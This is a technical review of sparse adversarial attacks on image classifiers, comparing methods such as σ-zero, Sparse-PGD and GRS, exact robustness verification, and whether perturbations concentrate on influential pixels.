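σ-zero replaces the count of changed colour values with a smooth function that has a usable gradient, Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + 0.001). On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as about 0.09. Each step adjusts the colour values to lower both this count and the margin, then cancels every change below a threshold. The threshold rises while the label is wrong and falls while it is right. The cancelling is essential, because Cinà and colleagues found that the smooth count alone led the attack to change every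 colour value slightly.

Sparse-PGD keeps a colour change and a location score for every pixel and updates both with gradients. It applies the colour changes only at the k pixels with the highest location scores. If the attack is failing and these k pixels stay the same for three steps in a row, it draws new location scores at random.

σ-zero and Sparse-PGD both use gradients to choose which pixels to change, but neither follows a fixed ranking of the pixels in the original image. A pixel stays in the set of changed pixels because changing it helps in combination with the other changes, even if its attribution in the original image is low.

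Other attacks use no gradients. The one-pixel attack, published in 2019, uses evolutionary search to choose which pixel to change and its new colour. CornerSearch, from the same year, first tests every pixel alone at each of the eight extreme colours, then tries combinations that favour the pixels with the largest effects. It therefore favours influential pixels by design, with influence measured as the effect of replacing a pixel. The single-pixel tests take more than 400,000 runs of the model for one ImageNet photograph.

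Sparse-RS starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. It then repeatedly swaps some of them for other random pixels, keeping each swap only if the loss falls, and swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. It doesn't use influence scores to choose pixels, but it does use the model's output to determine which swaps to keep.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses a simplified calculation to show why an attack should keep only the changes that help. Suppose 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels needs to include at least 10 helpful ones. A random set of 20 succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. If the attack instead swaps pixels at random and keeps only the swaps that help, it needs about 300 steps.

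The same paper's attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), adds gradients to this scheme. It draws pixels at random, favouring those with a high gradient-based score, and accepts a swap only if the true loss improves. A pixel's chance of entering the set is proportional to exp(z/4), where z is its predicted gain in standard deviations above the average, so a pixel three standard deviations above average is only about twice as likely to enter as an average one. GRS relies more on the gradient when removing pixels. It uses exp(z), so the same difference in score changes the chance of removal by a factor of about 20.

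GRS uses these settings because the gradient predicted the effect of removing a pixel much better than the effect of adding one. On five ImageNet models, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.43–0.65 for pixels already in the set, but only 0.06–0.12 for pixels outside it. On two of the hardened models, the 0.1% of outside pixels with the highest predicted gains were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07–0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02–0.05, which made the attack harder. These measurements come from partly attacked images, so they do not test attributions for the original photograph, but they show that a pixel can have a large gradient and still be a poor choice for a large change.

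GRS also works almost as well without the ranking. When an earlier version chose its pixels uniformly at random, the share of images that withstood the attack rose by only 0.5–1.3 percentage points in five CIFAR-10 tests. Accepting every swap raised that share by 11.5–29.2 points. Such attacks can therefore succeed with few pixels without ranking them by influence, though the pixels they end up with may still be influential.

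### How many pixels current attacks need

The table gives the share of test images that the model misclassifies after each attack. In most rows this includes images that the model already misclassified before the attack, so the attack success rate would be somewhat lower. The rows down to Sparse-RS are mainly of historical interest. The one-pixel results come from a later comparison in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025), which also introduces its own attack.

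| Attack | Images | Model | Changes | Share of image | Wrong label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-pixel attack | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1 | 0.1% or less | 35.2% |
| One-pixel attack, extended | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 3 | under 0.01% | 20.5% |
| SparseFool | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 50 colour values | 0.03% | 43.6% |
| JSMA variant | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 50 pixels | 0.1% | 42.6% |
| CornerSearch | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 50 pixels | 0.1% | 82.0% |
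| Sparse-RS | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 50 pixels | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| σ-zero | ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 24 colour values | 0.02% | 82.6% |
| σ-zero | ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 50 colour values | 0.03% | 95.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 44 colour values on average | 1.4% | 100% |
| Lin and colleagues | ImageNet | VGG-16 | 57 colour values on average | 0.04% | 100% |
| Sparse-PGD | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 50 pixels | 0.1% | 96.3% |
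| GRS | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5 pixels | 0.5% | 94.0% |
| GRS | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 10 pixels | 1.0% | 99.9% |
| GRS | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 20 pixels | 0.04% | 82.8% |
| GRS | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 50 pixels | 0.1% | 96.7% |
| GRS | CIFAR-10 | Nine hardened models | 20 pixels | 2.0% | 88.2–96.9% |
| GRS | CIFAR-10 | Model trained on sparse attacks | 20 pixels | 2.0% | 42.0% |

By 2022, attacks on ordinary ImageNet classifiers could already succeed by changing a tenth of a percent of the pixels. Since then, attacks have mainly become faster and more effective against hardened models. On ResNet-18, σ-zero takes about one second per photograph and changes a median of five colour values, while Brendel and colleagues' attack takes nearly four minutes and changes a median of seven. Cinà and colleagues count an image that the model already gets wrong as needing no changes, which probably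 lowers both medians.

Whether the budget counts colour values or pixels affects which attack looks best. Cinà and colleagues limited the number of colour values an attack could change, and σ-zero beat Sparse-PGD and two other attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons. With a limit of 20 pixels on the nine hardened CIFAR-10 models, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that σ-zero left 19–37% of the images correctly classified, while the better version of Sparse-PGD left 6–15%. The unit may not explain the whole reversal, because σ-zero is also designed to minimise the number of changes rather than use all of a fixed budget.

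Requiring an attack to fool the model on every image can greatly increase the number of changes it needs. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, Sparse-RS had to change 758 colour values on average to reach a 100% success rate on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues had reached 98.2% by changing 50 pixels, or at most 150 colour values. The papers used different settings, but some images are also much harder to attack than others. On a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist l1 attacks, σ-zero succeeded on 39% of images by changing 24 colour values, 73% with 50 and 99% with 100.

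The number of pixels an attack needs to change also depends on how the model was trained. The attacks in the last two rows of the table both changed 20 pixels, or 2% of the image, but the model trained on sparse attacks still labeled 58% of images correctly. Duhme and colleagues found that adversarial training generally made l1 attacks less sparse.

### Are very sparse perturbations easier to interpret?

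Lin and colleagues argue that earlier attacks changed too many pixels for anyone to see how they misled the model. Their attack starts from a dense perturbation that moves each colour value by at most four brightness steps. It then learns a weight for each change, with a penalty on the number of changes kept, and rescales the remaining changes within the valid colour range. Gradients determine both the starting perturbation and the pruning, so the attack takes influence into account by design. Influence here again means effect on the attack rather than attribution for the original label.

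They divide the surviving changes into "obscuring noise", which covers features of the true label, and "leading noise", which adds features of the wrong one. In their main example, VGG-16 labels a photograph of a candle as toilet tissue after the attack. They use Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a chosen label. For the original photograph, the map highlights the wick. Some of the changes cover the wick, and others fall within a shape that is highlighted for toilet tissue in the map of the attacked photograph. A second example, in which ResNet-50 labels a canoe as a wing, follows the same pattern.

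Two photographs illustrate this account but are too few to establish it. Lin and colleagues do not measure how often changes fall in the highlighted regions across a test set, or compare them with the same number of randomly placed changes. The category of leading noise is also hard to refute, because the second heat map is made from the perturbed image. If a perturbation raises the score for toilet tissue, a map of what supports that label would probably highlight some of the perturbed area.

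A person can inspect all the changes in a sparse perturbation and undo them one at a time. This makes the explanation easier to test than it would be for a dense perturbation.

### What exact verification can prove

A failed attack is weak evidence that no small set of pixels can change the model's prediction. On the CIFAR-10 model trained on sparse attacks, the two versions of Sparse-PGD could change up to 20 pixels and left 80.5% and 84.0% of images correctly classified. With the same limit, random search left 61.4% and GRS left 58.0%, while 56.3% of images withstood all four attacks. Someone who ran only Sparse-PGD would have greatly overestimated how many images can withstand 20 changed pixels.

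A verifier instead tries to prove that no set within the budget can change the label. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSBRANCH*, do this in four steps:

1. Replace the network's margin with a linear function that is never higher than the true margin for any image within the budget. The lowest value of this function is easy to find, because it comes from changing the k pixels with the largest possible contributions.
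2. If even that value is above 0, no change to k pixels can flip the label, and the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into cases, for example by requiring a certain number of the changed pixels to lie in a chosen group. Each case allows fewer perturbations, which usually gives a tighter bound.
4. Pass any remaining sets of exactly k pixels to an exact solver, which either proves that the set is safe or returns an adversarial example.

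Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks, mostly on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Both datasets use 28 × 28 greyscale images, which have 784 pixels. The table below totals the results over every pair of a network and an image it classified correctly. There are 1,076 pairs when the attack may change three pixels and 1,058 when it may change more, where they left out two networks.

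| Pixels changed | Attack already known | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 122 | 952 | 2 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

An attack that changes up to five pixels, or 0.6% of the image, exists for at least 30% of the pairs and is impossible for at least 61%, even though the networks are small. These proportions may not hold for ordinary models, since five of the networks were trained to resist sparse changes.

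For some images, Deng and colleagues proved that changing up to k pixels cannot produce an adversarial example and found one that changes k + 1, so the minimum is exactly k + 1. An attack alone cannot establish this, because finding an adversarial example gives only an upper limit on the minimum, and failing to find one does not rule out that one exists.

The method doesn't yet scale to the models in most attack papers. On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested one network of 4,852 neurons on ten images, allowing up to three pixels to change. The network classified nine of the images correctly. Four of those had known attacks, and the verifier proved four of the other five safe. The largest network they tested, which classified MNIST digits, had 34,688 neurons, and proofs for three pixels took 13 minutes on average. They did not test ImageNet models, for which the counts of 20 or 50 pixels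 remain upper limits on the number an attack needs to change.

All these counts come from methods that look for small sets of pixels and can usually give each chosen pixel any valid colour. So a few pixels can be enough to change a label, but attacks in general do not necessarily change only a few. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, their attack changed four colour values of a photograph, and VGG-19 mislabelled the result "mink" with 97.9% confidence. A standard dense attack on the same photograph produced the same label with 98.6% confidence but changed 150,523 of the 150,528 colour values.

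## Do image attacks concentrate their changes when they are free to spread them?

Image attacks on ordinary classifiers do concentrate their changes when free to spread them, but most of their success doesn't depend on it. The evidence comes from attacks with an l1 budget, which lets the attack choose how to spread the change across pixels, because an l0 budget would itself restrict the change to a few pixels.

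### Capping the largest change

Shirian and colleagues measured how much attacks rely on concentration by adding a second limit. The attack keeps its l1 budget B, but no colour value may change by more than a cap c:

‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

A cap of 1 has no effect because it equals the full brightness range. The other caps tested were 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

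An attack improves its perturbation in small steps, and any step may break these limits. A projection then moves the perturbation to the nearest one that satisfies them. It shrinks every change by the same amount λ, sets changes smaller than λ to zero, and reduces any that still exceed the cap to the cap. If applying the cap alone (λ = 0) leaves the total over the budget B, a numerical search finds the λ that brings it down to B.

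Suppose the budget is 0.5 and an update proposes changes of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Without a cap, λ is 0.15 and the projection gives (0.35, 0.15, 0, 0). With a cap of 0.3, λ is 0.1 and the projection gives (0.3, 0.2, 0, 0), so 0.05 of the change moves from the first value to the second.

The experiment used three attacks:

- l1-APGD, from Croce and Hein, adjusts the number of colour values it moves as it goes along.
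- SLIDE, from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, moves the 1% of values with the largest gradients by equal amounts. They introduced it because the standard gradient attack was highly inefficient under an l1 budget.
- FMN, from Pintor and colleagues, looks for the smallest perturbation that flips the label.

Shirian and colleagues ran three attacks on six ordinary classifiers, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for a total of 18 settings. The budget was 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet. The tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate was at most 32 steps in every setting, with a median of 8. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate, while the largest change fell by about 80% and the effective support rose by about 177%.

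The 97% partly reflects the selection rule, which admitted only caps that kept 95% or more. The tightness of the caps is more informative. Raising the threshold to 99% loosens the median cap from 8 steps to 32, so the last few percent of success seem to depend on larger changes.

In some settings, the cap raised the attack's success rate. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of photographs without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32 steps. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack failed to find perturbations that were available to it. More searching narrows such gaps. On ResNet-50, a cap of 64 steps gave l1-APGD an advantage of 4 percentage points after one run but only 2 after five. The retention figures therefore compare two imperfect searches. For SLIDE, they reflect both the cap and a more exact projection,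 which only the capped version used.

### Perturbations with the same total change

A capped attack might look more spread out only because it used less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on each image where a capped attack had succeeded, using the capped perturbation's l1 norm as the budget. The l1 norms of the two perturbations typically agreed to within one part in a million, and the uncapped attack succeeded on 97–99.8% of these images. The table gives medians, with the uncapped attack first.

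| Images and attack | Cap (steps) | Largest change (steps) | Effective support | Share of all colour values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l1-APGD | 16 | 78 → 16 | 37 → 90 | 1.2% → 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 32 | 73 → 32 | 38 → 55 | 1.2% → 1.8% |
| ImageNet, l1-APGD | 4 | 117 → 4 | 215 → 1,770 | 0.14% → 1.2% |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 8 | 39 → 8 | 502 → 981 | 0.33% → 0.65% |

The largest increase is roughly eightfold, from 215 to 1,770 values. Even then, the effective support of the spread-out perturbation is only 1.2% of the image at ResNet-50's standard input size. About 85% of its total change falls on the 1% of colour values it changes most, and practically all of it falls on the top 5%.

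The cap itself also accounts for much of the increase. An attack that changes each value by at most 4 steps must alter at least 1,275 values to use a budget of 20. If l1-APGD used its whole budget, its effective support was only about 40% above that minimum. This roughly matches the linear theory, in which the most efficient capped attack changes the most useful features up to the cap before it changes others.

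The experiment thus shows that attacks can succeed without large individual changes, but it is weaker evidence on whether they could succeed with a truly diffuse perturbation on the same budget. When the cap on ResNet-50 was tightened from 4 steps to 2, so that spending the whole budget required altering at least 2,550 values, l1-APGD's success rate was 10.7 percentage points below the uncapped rate. The effect of a tight cap varies between models, however. On WideResNet-28-10, a CIFAR-100 classifier, a 2-step cap did not reduce l1-APGD's success rate, although spending the whole budget there would require altering at least 510 of the 3,072 values, or 17% of the image.

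Diffuse perturbations also fool ordinary classifiers, but with a larger total change than concentrated ones. An l-infinity attack that moves every colour value of an ImageNet photograph by 4 steps makes a total change of about 2,360, more than a hundred times the l1 budget of 20.

### Clipping a finished perturbation

A simpler test would run the attack without a cap and apply the cap afterwards, cutting back every change that exceeds it. In the four-value example, this turns (0.35, 0.15, 0, 0) into (0.3, 0.15, 0, 0). The total drops to 0.45, and the attack cannot add the missing 0.05 to other values.

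On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16 steps, Shirian and colleagues found that l1-APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when it searched under the cap, but on 46.7% when they clipped its finished perturbations to fit the cap. The figures for FMN were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN's success rate probably falls so far because it looks for perturbations that only just flip the label, so removing even a little of one restores the original label. Someone who tested only clipped perturbations would wrongly conclude that these attacks need large changes.

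### How the optimiser shapes the perturbation

Some of the concentration comes from how the attacks update their perturbations. Croce and Hein's l1-APGD explores widely at first, then narrows the perturbation. Its first updates each adjust a fifth of all colour values, or about 614 on CIFAR-10. At regular intervals, it resets that number to two thirds of the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far. By the end, each update adjusts a number of values on the order of twice the budget, about 24 for a budget of 12.

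SLIDE changes 1% of the input values in every update, which is about 1,500 values on ImageNet. This may be why its uncapped perturbations on that dataset had more than twice the effective support of l1-APGD's. On CIFAR-10, where 1% is only about 31 values, the two attacks' perturbations had almost the same effective support.

Eilers, Duhme and Jiang also varied the norm, attacking nine classifiers on four datasets under lp budgets with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. For each combination of model, dataset and p, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value, which kept the attacks equally effective. They then computed the Gini index and Hoyer measure of the perturbations.

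In the linear theory, sparsity should rise steadily as p approaches 1, because the change concentrates increasingly on the features with the largest weights. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang found that sparsity rose as p fell from 2, most steeply between 1.8 and 1.4, but peaked near p = 1.3. On adversarially trained models, this peak was the highest point of the whole range. They rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before averaging, so the averages show where sparsity peaks but not how large the differences in sparsity are.

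They mainly blame a change of algorithm. They used l1-APGD at p = 1 and an attack called AFW for every higher value, including p = 1.01 as a stand-in for l1. But AFW produced all the perturbations between 1.01 and 1.3, so the switch can't explain why sparsity fell within that range. AFW may work poorly at low p, and they did report numerical instability below p = 1.01. At low p, each AFW step puts nearly all the change on the few values with the largest gradients. If different steps change different values, the changes could add up to a broad perturbation.

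The paper is inconsistent about which of the two attacks is sparser near p = 1. One passage describes l1-APGD's perturbations as noticeably less sparse than AFW's, and a later passage about the same curves describes them as sparser. AFW changed fewer pixels than l1-APGD on most models, but pixel counts ignore the size of each change. In the paper's examples, l1-APGD's changes gathered more on the main object in the photograph when the model was normally trained. The safest reading is that two optimisers with nearly the same norm can produce visibly different perturbations.

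They recommend p between 1.3 and 1.5 to balance sparsity against smoothness (how gradually the changes vary across the image), not to maximize sparsity.

### How adversarial training affects the spread

The two studies seem to disagree about adversarially trained models. Shirian and colleagues found that attacks on these models often relied more on large changes. The table gives the lowest cap, in brightness steps, that kept 95% of each attack's success.

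| Attacks used in training | Images | l1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | CIFAR-10 | 32 | 64 |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | CIFAR-10 | 64 | 64 |
| l-infinity | CIFAR-10 | No cap was loose enough | 64 |
| l-infinity | ImageNet | No cap was loose enough | 4 |

On ordinary models, l1-APGD still worked under caps of 2–16 steps. But on these hardened models it succeeded on only 9–29% of images even without a cap, so the comparison covers only the images that were easiest to attack.

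Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, by contrast, found that adversarial training generally made attacks less sparse. With p near 1, attacks on adversarially trained models changed almost the whole image.

The type of training could explain the difference. Under an l-infinity budget of ε, an attack can lower a linear score by ε‖w‖₁, so a model trained to resist such attacks learns to keep ‖w‖₁ small. Penalising the l1 norm tends to push many weights to zero and leave a few strong ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a close variant of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer. In the limit of ever more data and neurons and an ever smaller attack budget, training selects, from the classifiers with the lowest expected loss, one that minimises the average dual norm of the input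 gradient (the l1 norm for l-infinity training) plus a penalty on complexity.

Their experiments on larger networks support this. Input gradients became sparser as the l-infinity budget used in training grew, both for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training on l2 attacks did not increase sparsity on the Hoyer measure. If a model has only a few strong features, an l1 attack has to change weaker ones once the strong ones reach their cap, which would explain why l1-APGD needed large changes on the models trained against l-infinity attacks.

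By the same argument, training on l1 attacks should have the opposite effect. The dual norm is then l-infinity, so training penalises the largest weight and favours many weights of similar size. Such a model has no outstanding feature for an l1 attack to exploit, so the attack loses little by spreading its changes. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang trained on attacks with p drawn at random between 1 and 2, whose dual norms run from l-infinity to l2. An older result by Modas and colleagues is also consistent with the argument, since training on l-infinity attacks only slightly increased the share of the image that SparseFool changed, to 2.44%.

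This explanation is still a hypothesis. Lunk and colleagues did not measure the gradients of the models in the other two studies, and those models also differ in architecture. SLIDE's results on ImageNet count against it, since a cap of 4 steps did not reduce that attack's success on a model trained against l-infinity attacks.

The studies also set their budgets differently. Shirian and colleagues kept the budget fixed and accepted low success rates on hardened models. Eilers, Duhme and Jiang chose each budget to bring accuracy down to a third, which presumably required larger budgets for hardened models. Because each colour value can change only by a limited amount, a larger l1 budget spreads the change over more values. Some of the extra spread may therefore come from the larger budget rather than from what the model learned.

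Eilers, Duhme and Jiang conclude that perturbations must change more of the input to succeed against adversarially trained models. Their attacks did change more of it, but that doesn't prove that they had to, because an optimiser can tend to spread changes out just as it can tend to concentrate them. On nine other hardened CIFAR-10 models, the GRS attack produced wrong labels for 88–97% of images by changing just 20 pixels.

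It is also hard to show that an attack needs concentration, because a better search might succeed where a capped attack fails. On the CIFAR-10 model trained against l-infinity attacks, SLIDE kept 97% of its own success under a 64-step cap, but that was only 20.5% of images, compared with 28.5% for l1-APGD without a cap. Neither result establishes whether the remaining images require large changes. The evidence is much stronger for ordinary classifiers, because the capped attacks succeeded without large changes on most images.

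## Do changes to images fall on the pixels the model relies on?

Some image attacks clearly concentrate on influential pixels, while others barely do. Much of the difference comes from the perturbation budget and how each attack updates its perturbation. The studies also measure influence differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### An almost even spread

Shirian and Vadaei provide the most direct measurement. Under three standard attacks on ten hardened classifiers, 10.6–11.3% of the change fell on the most influential tenth of locations in a photograph. They ranked locations by the gradient of the true label's score, averaging its absolute value over the three colours at each location. The attacks favoured influential locations only slightly, and the correlation between a location's influence and the amount of change there averaged between 0.06 and 0.12.

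This could mean that influential pixels are not especially useful to an attack, or that these attacks search in a way that misses them. Shirian and Vadaei's own attack changes every colour value by the same amount in each update, regardless of the size of its gradient. In the linear theory, equal changes are best under an l-infinity budget but poor under an l1 budget. Without guidance, this attack had top-tenth shares of 10.5–10.7%, similar to those of the standard attacks.

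### Guiding an attack with a gradient map

To test whether a different distribution would work better, Shirian and Vadaei gave their attack a reward for changing influential locations:

reward = λ · Σ (Mᵢ − 1)|δᵢ| / B

Here Mᵢ is the influence of the location that holds colour value i, scaled to average 1. B is the total budget, and λ sets the strength of the reward. The attack maximises its usual objective plus this reward.

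Suppose four locations have influences of 2.2, 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 1.2, 0, −0.5 and −0.7. Changing every location by one step gives a sum of 0. Moving the fourth location's step to the first raises the sum to 1.9. The reward therefore favours moving change towards influential locations rather than adding more of it, and the budget and caps stay the same.

The table gives averages over the models for each dataset.

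| Images | Top-tenth share, standard attacks | Top-tenth share, guided attack | Success rate, best standard attack | Success rate, guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8–11.0% | 28.2% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.1–11.2% | 24.7% | 28.1% | 33.8% |
| ImageNet | 10.7–10.9% | 20.2% | 31.6% | 44.5% |

On individual models, the guided attack's top-tenth share was between 19% and 30%, and its success rate was 2.5–17.7 percentage points above the best standard attack's. The shares are higher partly because the same map guides the attack and ranks the locations. The more important finding is that, with the same budget, the attack succeeded more often when it put more of the change on influential pixels.

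### How much of the gain comes from influence?

Guidance also makes the perturbation less even, which might by itself help the attack. Shirian and Vadaei checked this by replacing the map with altered versions, using one model per dataset. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the top-tenth share according to the true map.

| Map that guides the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
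| None | 10.2% (10.7%) | 23.9% (10.7%) | 24.0% (10.5%) |
| True map | 19.6% (29.1%) | 37.9% (24.7%) | 36.8% (19.0%) |
| True map, smoothed | 17.6% (24.7%) | 34.4% (20.9%) | 36.2% (18.0%) |
| Random | 14.2% (13.7%) | 28.2% (13.4%) | 29.2% (13.6%) |
| Inverted | 14.5% (8.2%) | 25.9% (9.3%) | 23.4% (10.4%) |
| True map, without subtracting 1 | 3.9% (10.3%) | 13.7% (10.6%) | 20.4% (10.5%) |

A random map produced 31–43% of the true map's gain, even though in the linear theory moving change to random locations should gain nothing on average. The reward may instead help by removing changes that achieve little. Where the map value is below average, the reward pushes the change towards zero, and the change remains only if the attack's own gradient is strong enough to outweigh that push. This would also explain why the top-tenth share rose to 13.4–13.7% under a map unrelated to influence.

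The inverted map rewards changes to the least influential locations. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by 4.3 points even though the top-tenth share fell, so that share alone doesn't explain an attack's success. On ImageNet, the inverted map did not help.

Even so, the inverted map did not seem to steer the attack away from the most influential locations. The top 1% of locations received 1.26–1.35% of the change with the inverted map, compared with 1.07–1.16% without any map. The attack's own gradient was probably strong enough there to outweigh the penalty.

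The version without the subtraction did worse than no guidance. For perturbations that use the whole budget, the two rewards differ only by a constant and therefore favor the same distribution, so the update rule is probably the cause. Without the subtraction, enlarging any existing change raises the reward, even if that change does nothing to fool the model.

Too much guidance also lowered success. On CIFAR-10, the success rate peaked at 20.6% with λ = 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with λ = 1. The top-tenth share rose only from 28.2% to 30.2% over that range, because the caps allow little more than 30%. The drop in success probably came from a reward strong enough to override the attack's main objective, rather than from the small increase in alignment. On ImageNet, where the share was further from its limit, success kept rising until λ = 0.75, where the share was 24.5%.

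Two other controls support the conclusion that guidance helps. Guidance raised the success rate with all four attack objectives that Shirian and Vadaei tried, on all three datasets. The success rates also stayed the same when the attack ran one fewer step to offset the computation needed for the map.

The study is weaker evidence about what the best attacks do. A version of l1-APGD adapted to the same budget and caps beat the guided attack on all three models where Shirian and Vadaei compared them:

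| Images and model | Guided attack | Adapted l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 18.0% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 36.0% | 69.0% |

No top-tenth shares were reported for l1-APGD. It concentrates its updates on the values with the largest gradients, so its changes may well fall more on influential pixels than those of the standard attacks, but these results cannot confirm that. The almost even spread was therefore found only for weaker attacks under tight caps. All ten models had also undergone adversarial training, so the shares could be different on ordinary classifiers.

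### Attacks that cluster their changes

Studies that find clearer alignment often use attacks that cluster their changes. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called StrAttack. It divides an ImageNet photograph into squares of 13 × 13 pixels, computes the l2 norm of the changes in each square, and uses the sum of these norms as a penalty. Changes of 3 and 4 add √(3² + 4²) = 5 to the penalty if they are in the same square, but 3 + 4 = 7 if they are in different squares. The attack therefore tends to alter a few squares and leave the rest unchanged.

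StrAttack was compared with the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which looks for a perturbation with a small l2 norm without favouring clustered changes. Both attacks were targeted, meaning they had to produce a particular wrong label. When that label was chosen at random, StrAttack changed about 20% of a photograph's colour values and C&W changed about 98%. StrAttack's perturbation had the larger l2 norm, 1.06 compared with 0.68.

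To measure alignment, they used a class activation map, a heat map of the regions that support a given label, computed from the network's last convolutional layer. They marked the regions with the highest values and calculated

score = ‖change inside the marked regions‖₂ / ‖whole change‖₂.

Averaged over 500 ImageNet examples, the score was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for C&W. Squaring these scores gives the share of the squared change inside the marked regions, about 59% for StrAttack and 42% for C&W. If the regions cover 30% of the image, a change spread evenly across the image would score √0.3, or about 0.55. The same group used a 30% threshold in a later paper. If it also applies here, both attacks changed the marked regions more than an even spread would.

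StrAttack's penalty is designed to make the changes cluster, but it does not take pixels' influence into account, so the location of the clusters is a finding. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that StrAttack's advantage over C&W was small when they used a gradient-based saliency map instead of the class activation map.

C&W's smaller changes still contribute to its success. When Xu and colleagues kept only its largest changes, matching the number StrAttack makes, only 6.7% of C&W's adversarial examples still worked. As with clipping, this tests a finished perturbation, and a new search limited to those locations might have succeeded more often.

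The later paper, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), compared four attacks on 5,000 ImageNet examples. StrAttack had the highest alignment scores. An attack that updates every colour value by the same amount, like Shirian and Vadaei's, had the lowest. This order held for three kinds of heat map, so it probably does not depend on which kind is used.

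They also removed the perturbation from one square at a time and recorded how far the scores of the two labels moved back. The scores tended to move more when the square had been changed more. This correlation is partly to be expected, because undoing a large change will usually have more effect than undoing a small one. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the model relied on those squares in the original photograph.

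### Why the sparsest attacks can be less aligned

Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* that most sparse attacks limit the number and size of the changes but not their location. These attacks may therefore change pixels outside the influential regions, because an isolated pixel can be useful to an attack without belonging to one.

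*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) compares two versions of the same attack. The version that minimises the number of changed pixels sometimes changed pixels away from the main object, because they had more effect on the label. The version that minimises the number of changed pixel groups selected groups with a large combined effect, and these generally covered the regions highlighted by a class activation map. The evidence is a small set of example images, with no score for how well the changes align with those regions.

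A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *GSE*, Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta (2025) describe an attack that changes pixels in clusters. Each time it changes a pixel, it lowers the penalty for changing nearby pixels. After choosing the locations, it reduces the size of the changes there. They scored this attack and several others on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a saliency map that gives high values to pixels where a change would raise the target label's score and lower the true label's.

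The attacks that cluster their changes all scored higher than Sparse-RS and PGD0, which limit only the number of pixels. GSE scored highest, but it changes far more pixels than the best pixel attacks. Even when any wrong label counted as a success, GSE changed an average of 1,629 pixels per ImageNet photograph to fool ResNet-50, whereas GRS fooled the same model on most photographs with 20.

In this comparison, the attacks that can work with the fewest pixels were less aligned with the saliency map than the others. This may be because they can give each pixel an extreme colour, whereas the map estimates the effect of a slight change.

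### Where the change goes and where it matters

A perturbation can be spread evenly across an image while some parts of the perturbation matter much more than others, as in the linear example with an l-infinity budget. *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in real image classifiers.

They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid and measured the norm of the perturbation that an attack needs when it may change only certain regions. A region's attribution is its Shapley value for this norm, which reflects how much larger the perturbation must be, on average, if the attack cannot change that region. The norm is not finite when the attack may not change any region, so they added a narrow border around the image that the attack could always change.

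Under an l2 budget, the largest changes tended to fall in the regions with the highest attributions. Under an l-infinity budget, the changes covered the image evenly, while the attributions were concentrated in particular regions, such as the face in a portrait. Wang and colleagues rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and calculated how much it overlapped with the other attack's map, where identical maps score 1. Across three networks and four datasets, the overlap was 0.68–0.76 for the attribution maps and 0.47–0.67 for the maps of the changes. The attribution maps overlapped more in all 12 comparisons, although each comparison used only ten images.

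The norm therefore affected where the changes fell more than it affected which regions mattered. This also limits what we can conclude from Shirian and Vadaei's low shares.

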